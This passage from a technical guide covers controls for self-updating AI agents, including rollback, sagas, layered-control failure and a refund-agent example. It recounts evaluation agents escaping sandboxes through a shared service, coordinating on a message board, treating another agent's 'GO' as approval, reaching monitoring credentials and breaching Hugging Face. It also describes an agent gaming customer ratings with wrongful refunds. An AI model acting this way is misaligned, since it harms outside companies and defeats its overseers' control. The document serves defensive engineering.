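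Another system, Crab, gives a restored agent saved replies so that it doesn't repeat completed actions, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026). AgentRewind similarly uses its records of everything before the chosen checkpoint instead of running it again. But any outside calls the agent made after the checkpoint have still happened, and the new attempt may repeat them. The only safeguard is the agent's own note about the failed attempt, which may not mention those calls.

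### When an action stops halfway

A fault can leave an action with several parts half done. Sah and colleagues tested the two newer models on four tasks with such actions, introducing the fault at different moments. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent recovered, out of those in which it could do the task without a fault.

| When the fault struck | Simple retry | Retry with keys | Check first, then retry |
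|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

Keys made little difference because none of these four services recognised them. Checking the state before retrying worked well when the change was complete and the agent only lacked the confirmation. When the change was only partly complete, checking rescued one of the four tasks. There, the check showed that a new cloud service was already running, so the agent skipped to the next step. Another task failed because an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the recovery software had no step for removing it. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after their main study, so this comparison is more exploratory than the rest.

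For the shop, a half-finished action might be a refund that the provider has paid but the order system has not recorded. The harness should check both systems and complete only the missing part. If it has no tested repair for the state it finds, it should send the case to a person.

### Sagas: compensating in reverse order

Few researchers have built recovery into their agents. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works related to agents with lasting state and found that the works focus more on storing and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability", though they describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census.

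The main method for undoing effects on the world comes from databases. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long piece of work into smaller steps and pairs each step T with a compensating step C. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the idea to groups of AI agents. If step j fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything before it, starting with the latest:

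T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Their example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there, and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. It works in reverse order because later bookings depend on earlier ones. The traveller ends up with no bookings, as at the start, but may have lost some money to cancellation fees.

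A saga needs a working compensation for every completed step. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a delayed flight. These problems test whether agents keep track of constraints when plans change, but they provide little evidence about whether a compensation succeeds when it depends on a hotel or a customer. Kang and colleagues tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation list as a safety gate for customer-service agents, and average task reward rose in only 7 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Task reward measures completed tasks, so the gate may have prevented harm that the reward doesn't count.

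An operator also has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the most efficient point to return to is just before the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants. Going further back only discards good work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

The rule suits a single connected task but not a whole day at the shop. If the second refund of the morning was wrong, the rule would reverse every refund after it, including the ones customers were owed. Tickets don't depend on one another, so the shop should treat each ticket as its own saga and compensate only the wrong ones.

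### Allowing only what the system can undo

Another approach is to refuse any action that has no reliable undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use it for agents that repair faults in cloud systems. The system first scores how bad the fault is:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands from last to first. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

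With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. It solved 3 when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Like the AgentRewind results, this shows that an agent does much better if it can start again from a clean state.

The guarantee depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when the agent interacts with outside systems. The undo also can't erase what users experienced in the meantime, such as ten minutes of a worse outage caused by a failed repair.

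Under STRATUS's rule, the shop's agent could never issue a refund, because nothing restores the earlier state exactly.

### Delaying the effect

If an action can't be undone, the harness can delay it, for example by holding refunds in a queue. Zhai and colleagues recommend putting irreversible steps last, and Tallam includes deferral among the decisions a control system should be able to make.

A delay helps only if someone notices the fault before the delay ends. Suppose the harness had held every refund for three hours on the shop's bad day. When the $3,000 cap tripped after nine hours, 25 of the 75 refunds would still have been waiting. About 19 of those were not due, and staff could have cancelled them, cutting the loss from about $2,250 to about $1,500. Holding refunds until the evening would have prevented the whole loss if staff had checked the queue before releasing it.

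Delays don't suit every action. When a customer asks where a parcel is, a reply staged until evening would be of little use.

### Recovering from the 75 refunds

Suppose the shop had no such delay. The cap has tripped, and the agent has issued 75 refunds, about 56 of which were not due. The recovery could go like this:

1. **Stop.** The cap has blocked new refunds, but the agent is still answering customers with the bad note in its memory. Staff trigger the global stop.
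2. **Preserve the evidence.** They copy the current memory, the queues and the log to storage that the agent can't reach. If they restored the old memory first, they could overwrite the note that caused the problem.
3. **List the effects.** They download the payment provider's list of refunds and the email provider's list of sent messages, and match both to the log.
4. **Restore the agent.** The harness puts back the memory saved before last night's update, after checking that this version passes the current release tests. The agent stays off.
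5. **Compensate.** Staff sort the refunds with the policy program, judge the unclear ones themselves, and decide which payments to pursue.
6. **Notify.** They tell the affected customers what happened and what the shop is asking of them.
7. **Recheck.** They download the provider's list again and confirm that every refund has been dealt with and that no order has two.
8. **Restart.** A manager lets the agent resume in stages, with new credentials.

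Step 4 takes a few seconds and recovers no money. The work is in the effects from step 3:

| Effect | Number | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that were due | About 19 | Marks them as settled, so that nobody pays them again |
| Refunds that were not due | About 56, worth about $2,250 | Asks for the money back or writes it off |
| Tickets answered with the bad memory | About 375 | Searches the replies for promises of refunds and corrects them |

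To recover the 56 payments, the shop has to send each customer a payment link. If each request takes five minutes of staff time at $24 an hour, asking all 56 costs $112. If one customer in four pays, the shop recovers $560 and writes off about $1,700. It might reasonably decide not to ask, since the mistake was its own and the requests will annoy people. If it does ask, each payment link needs its own key, or a crash during the recovery could charge a customer twice. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as a separate kind of failure but did not test it.

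Returning the morning's 375 tickets to the queue after restoring the good memory is the most tempting mistake, and it would pay some customers twice. The restored agent would apply the policy correctly and refund the 19 customers who were owed money, but they already have it, so the shop would lose another $760. If someone replayed the tickets before replacing the bad memory, the agent could issue all 75 refunds again, worth $3,000.

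The spending cap might not prevent this. If the harness kept its spending counter in the checkpoint, the restore would set the counter back to its value before the bad day, and the agent could spend another $3,000. The counter, the list of used approvals and the record of refunds have to stay outside anything the operator restores. With the refund record intact, the harness would find an existing refund for each of the 19 orders and return the earlier result without paying again.

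Before restarting the agent, staff also have to deal with what caused the bad note. The ratings that led to it could distort the next nightly update too, and the 56 customers from this morning may have added more such ratings. Staff should exclude both sets from the update and change the reward so that a wrong refund earns nothing. Otherwise, the restored agent could write the same note again that night.

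## Combining the controls and testing them together

The shop's recovery depended on most of its other controls. Staff could list the 75 refunds because the log was complete, and sort them because the policy program applied the refund policy correctly. If the log had been incomplete or the program had made a mistake, staff would have pursued the wrong customers or missed some payments.

### What each control assumes

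| Control | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Capability bounds | Settings and credentials outside the agent's reach | The agent can widen its own access |
| Rewards | Evidence the agent can't write | The agent learns to produce the evidence |
| Independent verification | The original order and payment records | The judge approves the agent's own account |
| Release gate | Tests that the agent can't edit and that match current policy | A bad version passes |
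| Approvals | Accurate records, and few enough requests to read | A person approves something other than what happens |
| Budgets | Complete metering of every way to spend | Money leaves by a route nobody counts |
| Logs | A harness or proxy that handles every call | Some actions leave no entry |
| Global stop | A list of every credential and scheduled job | A forgotten copy carries on |
| Recovery | A complete log, and refund records outside the checkpoint | The shop misses some payments or pays twice |

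Some of these assumptions support several controls. If the agent obtains the payment credential, it can send a refund that bypasses the approval gate, the refund cap and the harness's log. The operator should therefore build the capability bounds first.

Soni built an agent system in an order that respects such dependencies. The system could propose changes to its own policy only after tests showed that it could reconstruct past decisions, resist hostile instructions, learn from feedback without loosening its rules, stop any agent immediately and keep each customer's data separate.

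### Which failures the controls cover

| Failure | Prevents | Detects | Limits | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that refunds please customers | Reward, release gate | Daily sample | Refund cap | Rollback of the memory, compensation for the payments |
| The agent opens another customer's order | Capability bounds | Log | Short-lived credentials | **Gap:** nobody can undo the disclosure |
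| The agent reports a refund that never happened | Check of the payment record before the reply | Daily match with the payment provider | Reply cap | A correction and the missing refund |
| The agent sends a harmful reply | Approval for unusual replies | Daily sample, complaints | Reply cap | **Gap:** a correction may come too late |
| The agent issues 20 wrong refunds every day | Release gate with a fixed anchor | Daily sample | **Gap:** the monthly cap trips only on day 24 | Compensation, in part |
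| The agent ignores a stop message | **Gap:** training only makes this rarer | Alert on any call after the message | Global stop in the harness | Compensation for what it did in the meantime |
| The written refund policy is wrong | **Gap:** the automated checks enforce it | Complaints, staff | Refund cap | Compensation |

Where the shop can't fill a gap, it can put more effort into the other columns. Nothing can repair a disclosure, so the check that an order belongs to the customer on the ticket needs especially thorough testing. No automated check will detect flaws in the policy it enforces, so the staff who handle complaints need a way to challenge the policy.

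### Why miss rates do not multiply

Suppose the release gate, the refund check and the daily sample each miss 10% of bad updates. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same bad update 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

Engineers rarely assume this. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps the most common method across industries. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together. Fleming's model deals with equipment breaking down, but the same split works for three controls that each have a miss rate p:

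joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here βp is the chance that all three controls miss for a shared reason, and ((1 − β)p)³ is the chance that they all miss for separate reasons. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is about 11 times the rate for independent controls, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

| Set-up | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
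| Three independent controls | 0.10% |
| Three controls, β = 0.1 | 1.07% |
| Four controls, β = 0.1 | 1.01% |
| Three controls, β = 0.05 | 0.59% |
| Three controls that each miss 5%, β = 0.1 | 0.51% |

A fourth control barely helps, while halving either the shared causes or each control's miss rate cuts the total roughly in half.

The value of β is hard to determine. Engineers estimate it from failure data, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 1–10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary and that fixing one or two weaknesses leaves β unchanged. The 10% used here for the shop is only an illustration.

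The model is pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause defeats every control. It can also be far too optimistic, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose 90% of bad updates are obvious and each control misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each control misses 91%. Each control misses 10% overall, but about 7.5% of bad updates get past all three, even if the controls share no equipment.

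Anthropic reports that attackers who hid instructions in Claude Opus 4.7's inputs succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. A self-adapting agent can also try many variations, and its updates keep the ones that get past the controls.

### Finding the shared causes

Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to it. If someone steals a password, the theft is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that three controls accept the same password. An operator can't prevent every theft but can give each control its own password. In the shop, the likely coupling factors are:

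- **One credential.** If one password opens the harness settings, the spending counter and the stop service, whoever has it can disable all three.
- **One model as agent and judge.** The judge will tend to misread the refund policy in the same way as the agent.
- **One administrator.** A person who can change the policy, approve the change and silence the alerts can defeat several controls with a single mistake.
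- **One logging service.** If the alerts, the approval screen and the recovery all read from it, an outage affects all of them.
- **One policy program.** The shop uses it to reward the agent, test new versions, check refunds and sort them during recovery.

A system can have far fewer independent layers than controls. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but Anthropic notes that only two are enforced from outside the machine's operating system. An agent that took full control of the machine could bypass the other four at once.

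Deliberately sharing a component can also help. Tallam argues that separate checks on the network, identity, device and data each have only part of the context, so they can miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps. In Tallam's design, one component with the full context makes the decision, and the action goes ahead only if every layer carries out its part. But a wrong decision then reaches every layer. The shop could use one well-informed check and keep a few simple limits, such as the refund cap, that apply whatever the check decides.

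### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI technical report describes how several layers of control failed. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each run to be isolated from the internet.

All the sandboxes could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and many runs used the same credential for it. OpenAI had set up the service partly so that agents would not have to contact the internet directly. Agents used it to leave messages for each other and later to get out of their sandboxes. Raftari points out that the service had become a supplier, a target and a shared memory at once, and that controls that look acceptable separately can still leave a path through all of them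 when combined.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the evaluation but, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts, decided that the evaluation could continue.
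- On July 4, heavy agent activity put the service out of action. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluations until July 19, after another alert, and linked them to the break-in the next day. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review by METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. The agents also entered an environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

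Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

Other layers were missing or weak. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations. The agents also had no good way to give up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

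One agent paused because the attack seemed outside its task, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as approval. A harness that accepts approvals only from identified people would have ignored that message. The agents later reached a store of 956 secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so a single intrusion threatened both the systems and their monitoring.

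OpenAI has since removed the package service from these research workloads. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It also monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is clarifying who may stop or restart a run and building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

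Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, so serious alerts now reach a person within minutes on any day. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to a model on its own computers and advises others to have one ready.

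OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is a weaker guide to the next one. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. A refund agent is very unlikely to attack another company, but a shared service or an ignored alert could make its controls fail too.

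### The shop's bad day with every control in place

If the policy program works, the controls prevent most of the shop's bad day. The agent gets no reward for wrong refunds, the release gate rejects the note about prompt refunds, and the harness refuses most refunds that are not due.

Suppose instead that an engineer updates the program on Sunday and a mistake makes it approve every $40 refund on a delivered order. That day, the agent issues several refunds that are not due, and the customers give it top ratings.

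| Time | What happens | Which control acts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:00 | The nightly job writes the note about prompt refunds | The reward counts Sunday's wrong refunds as correct | The note |
| Monday 02:10 | The harness tests the new memory | The release gate scores it with the faulty program and passes it | The note |
| Monday 09:00 | The new memory handles 5% of tickets for a day | The canary would stop at a seventh refund, but the agent issues only six | 6 refunds, 4 or 5 of them wrong |
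| Tuesday 09:00 | The new memory takes over all tickets | The refund check confirms every refund, so nobody has to approve them | 15 refunds, about 11 of them wrong |
| Tuesday 10:48 | The agent requests a 16th refund | The three-hour limit blocks it and alerts staff | Replies to customers |
| Tuesday 10:55 | An employee compares five refunds with the written policy | Independent verification finds several wrong ones | A few more replies |
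| Tuesday 11:00 | The employee stops the agent | The global stop blocks all calls and revokes the credentials | Nothing new |
| Tuesday 11:15 | Staff save the evidence and match the log to the payment provider's list | The log leads them to the faulty program | Nothing new |
| Tuesday 13:00 | An engineer repairs the program, and the harness retests the saved memories | Validated rollback restores one that passes | The payments already made |
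| Tuesday 15:00 | Staff contact customers and decide which payments to pursue | Compensation recovers some of the money | The rest of the loss |
| Wednesday 09:00 | A manager restarts the agent for order questions only | New credentials and a lower cap limit the restart | Slower service for a few days |

The canary missed this version, which it would catch on about 90% of days. Even so, the shop issued about 16 wrong refunds on Monday and Tuesday, totaling $630, compared with $6,000 on the original bad day. Staff also have to check about 130 replies for promises of refunds and review every refund since Sunday's change to the program.

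The reward, the release gate and the refund check all used the same program, so they failed together. The log accurately recorded that the program had confirmed each refund, but this was misleading because the check had failed. The controls that worked either counted refunds or had a person read the written policy.

The order of repairs matters for the same reason. If staff had restored an old memory before repairing the program, the release tests would have passed almost anything. An easy way to prevent the episode is to run every new version of the program on past refund decisions that experienced staff have checked.

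### A test plan for the whole system

Testing each control separately would not have revealed this problem. The shop also needs to test them together, in a copy of the system with a simulated payment provider:

1. **Map the dependencies.** For each control, list the credentials, servers, models, people and data it relies on. Anything that appears more than once is a possible shared cause.
2. **Plant a known fault.** Add the note about prompt refunds and record which control catches it, when, and after how many refunds. Add a harmless note as well, to check that the controls let it through.
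3. **Disable one control at a time.** Another control should catch the fault, and someone should get an alert that a control is off.
4. **Disable one shared cause at a time.** Make the policy program approve everything, cut off the logging service, or assume that an attacker has the administrator's password.
5. **Rehearse the stop and the recovery.** Use a member of staff who didn't build the system, and hold at least one rehearsal at a weekend. Start an unlisted copy of the agent beforehand to check that it stops too, then restore a checkpoint and confirm that nobody gets a second refund.

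Removing layers one after another shows how much each adds. For the planted note, the results should look roughly like this:

| Switched off | What catches the note | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release gate | None |
| Policy program | Canary, on most days | About 5 ($210) |
| Policy program and canary | Three-hour limit | About 11 ($450) |
| Those and the three-hour limit | Daily cap | About 56 ($2,250) |
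| Those and the daily cap | Nothing, unless a person checks | 150 ($6,000) |

Soni keeps the deliberately broken models in the test suite, so a release fails if the checker stops detecting them. The shop can do the same with its planted note, as long as it keeps the tests out of the nightly update's training data.

To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1.1%, the shop would need to plant about 280 different faults and have every one caught. For 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. Few operators could run that many tests involving people, so looking directly for shared causes is a better use of their time.

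The tests also go out of date. Soni reruns the whole suite on every change, and the suite grew from 122 to 563 tests as the system gained new abilities. OpenAI warns that security gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. After every nightly update, the shop can automatically repeat the planted note, the forbidden calls from the sandbox test and a test refund that must appear in the log. It could rehearse the full stop and recovery procedure every three months and after any change to the model, the harness or the payment system.

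### Matching the controls to the stakes

Not every agent needs all of these controls. The right amount depends on what the agent could do before someone stopped it and whether the operator could repair the damage.

| Agent | Worst plausible result | Reasonable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises internal documents and updates its own notes | A misleading summary | Read-only access, a saved copy of the notes, a computing budget and a person who reads the summaries |
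| Issues refunds of up to $40 | A loss of a few thousand dollars | Every control, mostly automated, with a small daily sample |
| Makes large payments or changes production databases | A loss the company can't recover | Every control, with separate administrators for the log and the stop, two approvers, and a person's approval for every self-update |

Computing time is a weak argument against adding layers. Soni measured 0.021 milliseconds per request for all the control software, about 0.008% of the time the model took. Tallam's decision component took a few microseconds. Both figures come from the designers' own software, and neither includes time spent waiting for a person.

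Human review costs much more. If reviewing the daily sample takes 15 minutes at $24 an hour, it costs about $2,190 a year, slightly less than the loss from one bad day under the $3,000 cap. The review is probably worth the money, because it can also find slow losses that the daily cap misses.

More layers also block more good work. If three controls each wrongly block 2% of valid refunds, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 5.9% of valid refunds until staff step in. A fourth such control would raise this to 7.8%. It would lower the joint miss rate in the earlier example only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Anthropic treats too much friction for expert users as a failure, along with too much trust in inexperienced ones.

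Complexity can also make a system less safe, because every added layer has its own settings, credentials and bugs. OpenAI's package service shows that a component meant to reduce risk can become the way around the other controls. Using different software for each control reduces shared causes of failure, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because it adds complexity and maintenance errors. OpenAI's repairs took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

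The shop would probably benefit more from giving the stop service its own credential and checking the policy program against staff decisions than from adding another model to judge refunds. Each of these changes takes little work and removes a cause that could disable several controls at once.
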